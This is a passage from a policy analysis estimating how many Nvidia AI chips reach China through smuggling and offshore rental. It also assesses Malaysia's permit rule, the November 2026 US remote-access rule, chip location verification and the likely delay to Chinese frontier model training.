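| With Epoch AI's smuggling estimate as well | 660,000 | 2.03 million | 33% |
| Without Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei as well | 660,000 | 1.82 million | 36% |

Epoch AI describes the documented cases, almost 300,000 H100e, as about a quarter of what China imported lawfully or made itself, which implies a total of roughly 1.2 million H100e for lawful imports and domestic production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in its figure for China, and ChinaTalk's numbers for those three companies add up to 1.16 million. Epoch therefore probably left the smaller Chinese chipmakers out of the 1.2 million total.

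Epoch's total is better for judging how well the United States keeps chips out of China, and ChinaTalk's for judging how much computing Chinese developers can do, since they can train models equally well on rented and smuggled chips.

Two checks suggest that ChinaTalk's total is roughly right. A colleague separately estimated how much capacity China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e before they compared notes. A reader of the article then pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. If the speech's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it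 equals only half as many H100s.

The smuggled share also depends on what the chips are used for. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. Each counts as only 0.15 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at answering users' queries. If each H20 counted as one H100e, the total would rise to 4.1 million, and the smuggled share would fall from 16% to 11%.

### Lawful imports and Chinese-made chips

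H20s make up three-quarters of the foreign chips that China imported lawfully through 2025, but slightly less than half of the total computing capacity of those imports. Most of the other chips are A100s, A800s and H800s that arrived before October 2023.

The H200 has added little since then. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025. That is less than a third of the 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed alone is known to have imported into Southeast Asia. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. This fits Grunewald's estimate if there were about four such companies.

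According to the same report, another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At one H100e each, they would more than double China's lawful foreign supply if Beijing let them in, and they nearly match Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Smuggled chips' share of China's compute could therefore fall sharply even if smuggling stayed the same.

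#### Huawei's output

Chinese-made chips supply more of China's AI compute than lawful imports do, and Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that domestic capacity. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together worth about 701,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other companies contribute about 204,000 H100e.

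These figures use the makers' advertised speeds. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If Chinese chips achieved only half their advertised speed, they would contribute about 450,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's total, and the combined share of smuggled and rented chips would rise from 52% to 62%.

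Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). An IFP estimate, which Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million for all US companies, including Nvidia. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei will make 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Smugglers brought more than that into China in 2025 if Epoch AI's central estimate of 480,000 H100e is right.

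The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI expects China's own HBM production to grow quickly, so that Nvidia will have only 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, compared with 73 times in 2026. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte, up from almost three times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Huawei's computing output at around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

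Huawei has postponed its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers already want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). This shortage gives Chinese companies a continuing motive to use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

#### The Horinger data center

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of a large installation of Chinese chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that the site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware. Horinger is one of China's largest data centers by AI computing capacity, but has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least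 2028.

The 286 megawatts is a maximum, since some of the halls may be partly empty. A site with that much power could run about 400,000 H100e if it were filled with the mix of Nvidia chips that Epoch AI assumes in the Supermicro case, which would need about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity, so the site's real capacity must be lower. China has plenty of power, and smuggled Nvidia servers can put more of it to use for AI than the same number of Huawei servers.

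### How Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Grunewald writes that renting chips abroad is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, though a US rule from November 2026 now restricts it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can also lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

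In 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train on Nvidia chips there. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs* quotes a press report in which people in the industry said they did this because smuggling had become harder, partly due to American pressure. Renting chips abroad was therefore partly a substitute for smuggling them.

Hard drives are a practical way to move training data. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take almost two months. Video takes up far more space than text. The finished model is much smaller than the data, so the engineers can bring it home on a single drive or send it over the internet.

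Signal delay between China and offshore data centers is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk makes this argument. The chips exchange results with each other thousands of times during training, but they are all in the same place, and almost nothing needs to reach China until the run is over. A reader who made this objection in the article's comments suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Rented capacity may also be scattered across many sites, which is a problem because ten clusters of 5,000 chips cannot easily do the work of one cluster of 50,000.

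#### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Alibaba, Megaspeed's best-known rental customer, also reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald. When *New York Times* reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors lived in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* traces the company back to 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state.

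If Alibaba or another Chinese company really controlled Megaspeed, Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia would have needed an export licence, but Alibaba would have got the same amount of computing from them either way.

The 86,000 chips Nvidia found in its audit would equal 86,000 H100e if all were H100s or H200s, and about 215,000 if all were B200s. That is 8% to 21% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented capacity. The true figure is probably near the low end, because Megaspeed may also have rented chips to customers outside China and some of its servers may not have been running.

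### How much capacity do they rent?

ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100e comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, and ChinaTalk considers it the most uncertain of the four sources. The simulation starts with clusters built abroad for particular Chinese companies. The biggest uncertainty among these is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle operates for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The simulation then adds Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, as well as ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports. Finally, it multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier has the same weakness as Epoch AI's detection rate for smuggling.

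The cloud companies could replace much of this guesswork with data. ChinaTalk asked the four main American providers what percentage of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rent chips overseas.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already increase China's computing power by more than 60%. For example, the five largest US cloud and internet companies own more than 70% of the world's AI capacity, or about 14 million H100e. If Chinese customers rented 5% of that, they would gain 700,000 H100e, equal to 60% of the 1.16 million that China had in Huawei chips and lawfully imported Nvidia and AMD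 chips.

Malaysia's data center capacity shows that ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100e is possible, but is poor evidence that it is correct. About half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. At 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, those 700 megawatts could in principle run the full million in Malaysia alone. But many of the data centers also run ordinary servers and storage, and the country had less capacity at the end of 2025.

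Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad in late 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says some had asked data center operators to reserve capacity before US rules tightened, and a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same. The report relies on three unnamed people and gives no quantities.

IFP forecast that Chinese companies' remote access to chips would grow from about a million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarizes a *South China Morning Post* story on the IFP study. China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, so rented chips would rise from 22% of the total to 32%. IFP made this forecast before the November rule, so it is better read as an estimate of what Chinese companies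 would have rented without the rule.

### Do offshore chips make up almost half?

Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". ChinaTalk's medians give a slightly higher share of 52% (1.48 million of 2.84 million H100e). Using Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling instead raises the share to 55%.

The claim holds only if rented chips belong in China's total, although a US rule or a cloud company can cut off access to them overnight. Without rented chips, the offshore share is the smuggled share of 25 to 36%. The claim also requires measuring compute in operations per second. If each H20 counted as one H100e, the offshore share in ChinaTalk's figures would be 36% instead of 52%.

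The offshore share also depends on the two least certain quantities, the numbers of smuggled and rented chips. The share is 37% if both are at the low ends of ChinaTalk's intervals and 70% if both are at the high ends. Either extreme is unlikely, since both estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction.

Combining the two routes removes one source of error. Nobody knows whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are in China or are running for Chinese customers in Southeast Asia. If an estimator puts them in the wrong category, the smuggled share changes but the combined offshore share doesn't. The combined share would be too high only if the same chips were counted in both categories or were unused in a warehouse.

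ChinaTalk's figures were almost a year old when Grunewald was writing. With IFP's more recent total of 4.6 million H100e, including a million rented, the share depends on how much smuggling continued in 2026. If it stopped completely, Epoch AI's 660,000 and the rented million would be 36% of the total. If smugglers kept up their 2025 pace until the end of October, they would have added about 400,000 H100e, raising the share to 45%, which fits "almost half".

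The evidence on smuggling in 2026 is mixed. Prices on China's resale market rose steeply, which could mean that fewer chips were getting through. But Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts each, that is 1.2 million chips. They would amount to 1.2 million H100e if all were Hopper chips, or about 2.1 million if the mix of models matched the Supermicro case. Even the lower figure is well above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025, and the higher one is above the top of Epoch's interval.

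SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data it sells to subscribers, but it also cites trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap proves little, because China records imports by country of origin, so any Taiwanese server that passes through a third country adds to it. The prices are more informative, because records for Malaysia and Indonesia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips, though not all necessarily went to China.

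Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reaches a similar share by a different method. The research firm estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much computing capacity as Chinese firms can use. With strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no more H200 licences, it would have 12 times as much. If American capacity is the same in both cases, smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H200s must together provide about half of China's total. Smuggled and rented chips alone would provide somewhat less than half.

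### China's share of the world's AI compute

All of these quantities are small compared with what the United States has. Epoch AI has published two measures of China's share of the world total, which treat smuggled chips differently.

| Measure | China's share | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ownership data, end of 2025 | just over 5% | Left out | Left out |
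| Epoch AI's import data, since 2022 | about 10% | Included only where customs records show them | Counted in the country where they are |
| ChinaTalk's total | about 14% | Included | Included |

The ownership data come from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI notes that they track who owns chips, not who uses them, so a chip that Oracle owns and ByteDance uses counts as American. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total and almost twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. China's share has fallen because American companies have bought chips faster.

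China's lawful chips make up just over 5% of a world total of about 20 million H100e. Adding the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into the country would raise China's share to about 9%.

That is close to the 10% in Epoch AI's import data, which are compiled from customs records and include chips that China makes itself. Those records omit smuggled servers that importers declared as something else. The two figures also cover different periods and chips, so they may be close partly by coincidence. In the import data, the United States has 72% of the world's AI capacity, about seven times China's share.

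Whether the number of smuggled chips seems large therefore depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of the world's stock, but about as much as xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the end of 2025.

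## Does closing one country's route cut the flow or move it?

When a government closes a smuggling route, some of the chips that would have used it reach China another way. Criminologists call this displacement. The displaced share is the part of the blocked flow that reappears by another path, so

real reduction = blocked flow × (1 − displaced share).

The gap between Malaysia's trade records and China's equals about 107,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, or 53,500 a year. If smugglers shipped all of these chips and Malaysia then stopped the whole flow, the effect on China's supply would depend on how much of the flow shifted to other routes. If 20% shifted, China would receive about 43,000 fewer chips a year, or 15% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling in 2025. If 80% shifted, it would receive about 11,000 fewer, or 4%.

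A Chinese company that cannot get servers smuggled out of Malaysia may rent servers there, as some did in 2025, rather than smuggle them through a neighbouring country. A count of smuggled chips would then fall by the number the company would have smuggled, even though it would have as much computing power as before.

Sellers can also change when they ship. The alleged rush of Supermicro servers to China in the spring of 2025 probably happened because the sellers expected a US permit rule for Thailand. If that rule had taken effect, shipments would have dropped sharply afterwards, partly because the sellers had already shipped so many chips.

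### Malaysia's permit rule

Since July 2025, anyone sending US AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit. According to the World Trade Organization's 2026 record, the rule rests on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against weapons proliferation that covers transit and brokering as well as exports. Customs officers could therefore seize the two consignments at Kuala Lumpur's airport in 2026, even though the servers were only passing through. But the rule does not affect a server that stays in Johor and runs a Chinese customer's code.

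The possible explanations for a narrower gap between the two countries' records after July 2025 would leave different traces in the statistics.

| What changed | China's recorded server imports from Malaysia | Malaysia's recorded server exports to China | China's recorded server imports from other transit countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling fell | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| Exporters declared more shipments | Little change | Rise | Little change |
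| Smugglers moved to other countries | Fall | Little change | Rise |
| Importers described servers as other goods | Fall | Little change | Little change |

A fall in China's recorded server imports could mean either less smuggling or better-disguised smuggling, so researchers would also have to check whether China's imports of computer parts rose. A move to other countries is easier to spot. Suppose China's monthly server imports from Malaysia fell by $100 million, while those from Thailand, Indonesia and India together rose by $60 million more than their earlier trend implied. About 60% of the lost trade would have moved to those countries, provided nothing else explained the rise. The share that moved would be higher if some of the other $40 million worth of servers took routes that customs statistics miss.

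Thailand's best-known import surge came too early to be a result of Malaysia's permit rule. OBON, the reported buyer in the Supermicro case, sharply increased its imports in April and May 2025. Smugglers who wanted to leave Malaysia after the rule was introduced could therefore have used a Thai route that already existed.

Later evidence does not suggest that Malaysia's rule cut the total flow by much. SemiAnalysis, relying partly on records for Malaysia and Indonesia, values the 2026 trade in high-priced servers at $11 billion or more. That is over three times the Malaysian gap for the previous two years combined. However, the figures cover different countries, and some of the servers may not have gone to China.

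In late 2025, several months after the rule took effect, an eight-chip B300 server sold in China for about the same price as in the United States. If the rule had made chips scarce, sellers could probably have charged a premium. Prices did not rise steeply until 2026, when several other restrictions were also tightening. The similar prices in late 2025 are consistent with a high displaced share, but also with a permit rule that stopped few shipments.

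### What the November 2026 rule requires

The United States took a broader approach with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says all five present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. OBON would have needed a licence for its Supermicro servers, for example, but Google does not need one to equip its own data center in Malaysia.

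The rule also limits remote access, and this part applies worldwide. Exporters need a license if they know chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting outright.

The threshold for a significant volume is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100's TPP is about 15,800 (990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits each). The threshold is therefore

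12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or roughly 300 B200s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, almost three times as much capacity. On 760 of the same chips, that run would have taken about five months instead of 57 days. The threshold would slow a training run of that size considerably, but would not make it impossible.

A company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. To prevent this, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. Ten sites that aren't linked might still escape the limit, but they would be much less useful for one large training run, though good enough for answering users' questions or running small experiments.

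The biggest exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, and several of the Chinese companies that rent the most capacity, including ByteDance and Alibaba, run large recommender systems. An exporter relying on the exception therefore needs to know what software the customer runs as well as who the customer is.

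Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. The rule also covers a data center that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to serving Chinese customers.

#### Where the flow could go next

The two parts of the rule should displace different amounts of smuggling. A smuggler can avoid the country licences by ordering through a sixth country, such as India, which is not on the list even though C4ADS traced some shipments through it. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, but probably only after smugglers have begun using them. Front companies could also look for a partner with an American parent company to qualify for the exemption, which would make the reporting requirement important.

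Companies cannot avoid the remote-access limit by moving a data center to Japan or Europe, but they can still try to hide who their customers are. BIS therefore requires exporters and data centers to check for indirect Chinese ownership. Megaspeed's change of ownership in 2023 suggests that these checks may be hard to do.

On November 24, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as Mustaffa reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Listing the affiliates makes it harder for Megaspeed to continue under another existing name, though its owners could still set up a new company.

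Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the new rule a positive step but points out another gap. Companies can still sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese firms in the United States, such as Megaspeed's supplier Aivres. Under the rule, Aivres would need a licence to send the chips on to Singapore or Malaysia.

Limits on renting chips may also push some buyers back to smuggling, as Nvidia's cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business probably did. If some Chinese companies replace lost rentals with smuggled chips, tighter remote-access rules could increase smuggling while still reducing China's total supply.

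### Reactions and costs in the host countries

According to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026), Nvidia quickly warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. The company later said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and which services operators could provide to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

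Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would refuse similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as a response to the new rule. But his remarks concerned chips made in Malaysia, while the rule restricts chips entering the country, so they do not show how strictly Malaysia will police Chinese rentals.

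BIS has given host governments a reason to cooperate by saying it will consider import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysia has much to lose because its data center industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment, 35.2% of the national total. On November 17, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the sector, fell by as much as 19.35%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

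Some of the damage came before the rule. By November 13, banking executives had told Teoh that about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data center arm is a partner of Nvidia, lost about $1.3 billion that week, an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. These losses reflect the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls, so attributing all of them to the rule would overstate its cost.

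Forecasts of lost construction also need care. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never materialize. To lock in the price, he said, operators often reserve far more electricity than they currently need, with half of it set aside for Chinese clients. Malaysia's trade minister put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts. That is almost 17 times the industry's estimate of 1,400 megawatts of capacity, so much of the demand might never have materialized anyway.

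Some companies will also be hurt more than others. Lenders are now wary of projects that depend on Chinese customers, but data centers that host shopping sites or social media may avoid the worst effects. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers still needs a licence to import advanced chips, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not.

### What location verification would add

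Officials who control chip exports through licences also need to know where the chips went. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET examined five ways to find out: physical inspections, inspections by video, inspections by mail, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise explained their findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria.

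A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the signal, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

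The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

The main benefit for enforcement would be leads. If a batch of servers stopped responding a month after delivery, BIS could investigate instead of waiting for a tip. Smugglers would also have to spend money to evade the checks, which would deter some of them, though Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how many.

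Location checks could improve the estimates even more than they improve enforcement, because they would let officials check a random sample of exported chips. Suppose officials drew 1,000 chips at random from the sales records for Southeast Asia and could not locate 40. The missing share would be 4%, with a 90% interval of about 3 to 5%, or 30,000 to 50,000 chips if the records covered a million. Some of those chips might be switched off or in storage, so the figure would be close to an upper limit on diversion from that group.

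Repeating the exercise would also measure displacement. If the missing share fell from 4% to 1% in Malaysia but rose from 1% to 3% in Thailand, and the two countries had bought equal numbers of chips, about two-thirds of the flow cut in Malaysia would have moved to Thailand.

#### Limits of the method

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always neighbouring data centers, or even Johor Bahru from Singapore. Well-resourced adversaries might also fake a chip's location, for example by copying its secret identifying key to a device in another country.

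A location check also cannot detect remote access. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify, and the November rule depends on all three. A ping can show that a chip is in Johor, but operators need customer records to show that ByteDance is renting it and some knowledge of the workload to show that it is running a recommender system.

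Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its own location tool. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and covers more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin or what will happen to companies that refuse.

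The tool also relies on signed reports that only Blackwell and newer chips support. Older chips, which Epoch AI assumes made up about half of those smuggled in 2025, would therefore be much harder to track.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by the end of that month.

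The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He has no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that no form of tracking is feasible.

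### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Opponents of mandatory tracking worry about its effect on lawful buyers. The technology industry association ITI argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would make American hardware look less private and reliable, and push important customers towards alternatives. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also questions whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, which suggests that rivals could exploit such doubts even when they are unfounded.

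The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues the opposite. It says that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers to Chinese chips and looser rules that allow more smuggling, but with them, officials could approve more exports. This is plausible for a Malaysian company that can show its chips have not moved, but only if BIS gives such companies easier access.

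Foreign buyers are unlikely to switch to Chinese chips soon, since Huawei has postponed its plans to sell AI chips abroad. A data center in Johor that loses access to Nvidia chips may therefore have to wait or do without. The longer-term risk is greater, because buyers who decide American supply is unreliable may switch once Chinese companies have chips to spare.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the more practical objection that a chip's location in Singapore does not, on its own, show whether the chip is serving an American company or a Chinese intermediary. This is a good reason not to rely on location checks to enforce limits on renting chips, but a much weaker objection to using them against smuggling, where the main question is whether the chip has left Singapore.

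Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will circumvent any single point of control. They probably will, but a control can be useful without stopping everyone. Feldgoise says the realistic goal is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. If a rule blocked 100,000 chips a year and smugglers rerouted 60,000 of them, China would still receive 40,000 fewer, and the rerouted chips would probably arrive later and cost more.

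## How much would closing the routes slow Chinese frontier training?

If the United States completely closed both offshore routes at the start of 2027, China's total AI compute would be roughly 9 to 13 months behind schedule by the end of that year. Its best models would probably fall behind by less, perhaps two or three months, because more efficient methods and learning from American models partly make up for missing chips. These figures are illustrative and depend on uncertain estimates of how many chips come through each route, and on a recent relationship between compute and capability that may not last.

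### A formula for the delay

Suppose China's compute doubles every year and half of it suddenly disappears. China needs a year of growth to get back to where it was, so anything that depends on its total compute happens a year late. More generally,

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g),

where f is the share of compute lost, g is the factor by which compute grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to three estimates of the offshore share.

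| Share lost (f) | Basis | Delay if g is 2 | Delay if g is 3.3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 16% | Smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's count | 3 months | 2 months |
| One third | Smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate | 7 months | 4 months |
| One half | Smuggled and rented chips together | 12 months | 7 months |

Faster growth shortens the delay because China replaces the lost chips sooner.

### How fast does China's compute grow?

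The best available figure for China's total is probably IFP's forecast from before the November rule. In that forecast, the total grows about 1.9-fold, from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

The largest Chinese training runs have grown faster. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in late 2024. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵. That is a sevenfold increase in 19 months, or about 3.5-fold a year. Two runs by different companies are weak evidence of a trend, however. Moonshot also has not said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the amount that the Chinese delivery company Meituan disclosed for its own model.

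Training runs can grow faster than the total stock of chips for a while if developers put a larger share of their chips into the biggest run or let it last longer. This cannot continue indefinitely, so 1.9 is the safer figure for a delay measured over several years.

### Chips already in China stay there

Closing a smuggling route doesn't remove the chips already in China, so the loss of compute would build gradually instead of happening at once, as the formula assumes. Suppose China has 100 units of compute, a third of them smuggled, and both the lawful and smuggled stocks double each year. Without a closure, it would have 200 units a year later. With one, it would have 133 lawful units and the original 33 smuggled ones, a loss of 17% rather than a third. The loss would rise to 25% after two years and 29% after three.

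A rule on rented chips can end existing contracts as well as prevent new ones. The next table uses IFP's forecast that rented capacity will grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. It also assumes that smugglers would otherwise keep bringing in 480,000 H100e a year, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, and that IFP's total includes those chips.

| What closes at the start of 2027 | H100e lost by the end of 2027 | Share of China's total | Delay if g is 1.9 |
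|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smuggling | 480,000 | 5% | 1 month |
| New rentals | 1.8 million | 20% | 4 months |
| All rentals | 2.8 million | 32% | 7 months |
| Smuggling and all rentals | 3.3 million | 37% | 9 months |

Closing the rental route would therefore deprive China of about six times as much compute in the first year as ending smuggling would. The difference would be smaller if smuggling had kept growing as it did in 2025, when smuggled compute tripled in H100-equivalents.

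The nine-month estimate may be too low, because the formula uses a growth rate of 1.9-fold a year for China's remaining supply. Without smuggling or rentals, the supply in this forecast grows only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, China would need about 13 months to make up the loss.

The table's figures also apply only if none of the lost compute is replaced through other routes. If half of it were, the loss in the last row would fall to 19% and the delay to about four months.

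### Scattered chips or a few big clusters?

A national total of smuggled chips does not show who has them. The effect of closing the routes depends heavily on whether the chips are spread among hundreds of small buyers or concentrated in the clusters that train China's leading models.

Developing a leading model takes only a small part of the smuggled compute. If Moonshot had trained K3 on H100s as efficiently as DeepSeek trained V3, at about 35% of their peak speed, the final run would have needed about 9,000 of them for 90 days. Cunningham writes that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. At a fifth, developing K3 would have taken about 11,000 H100s for a year, or less than 2% of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

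A partial closure might do little to slow the best-funded developers. If enforcement stopped nine-tenths of a flow of 480,000 H100e a year, the remaining 48,000 could still support four training programmes of 11,000 H100s each, provided the chips went to the companies running them. But training needs keep rising, and at 3.5-fold growth a year, a programme that took 11,000 H100s in 2026 would take about 135,000 in 2028.

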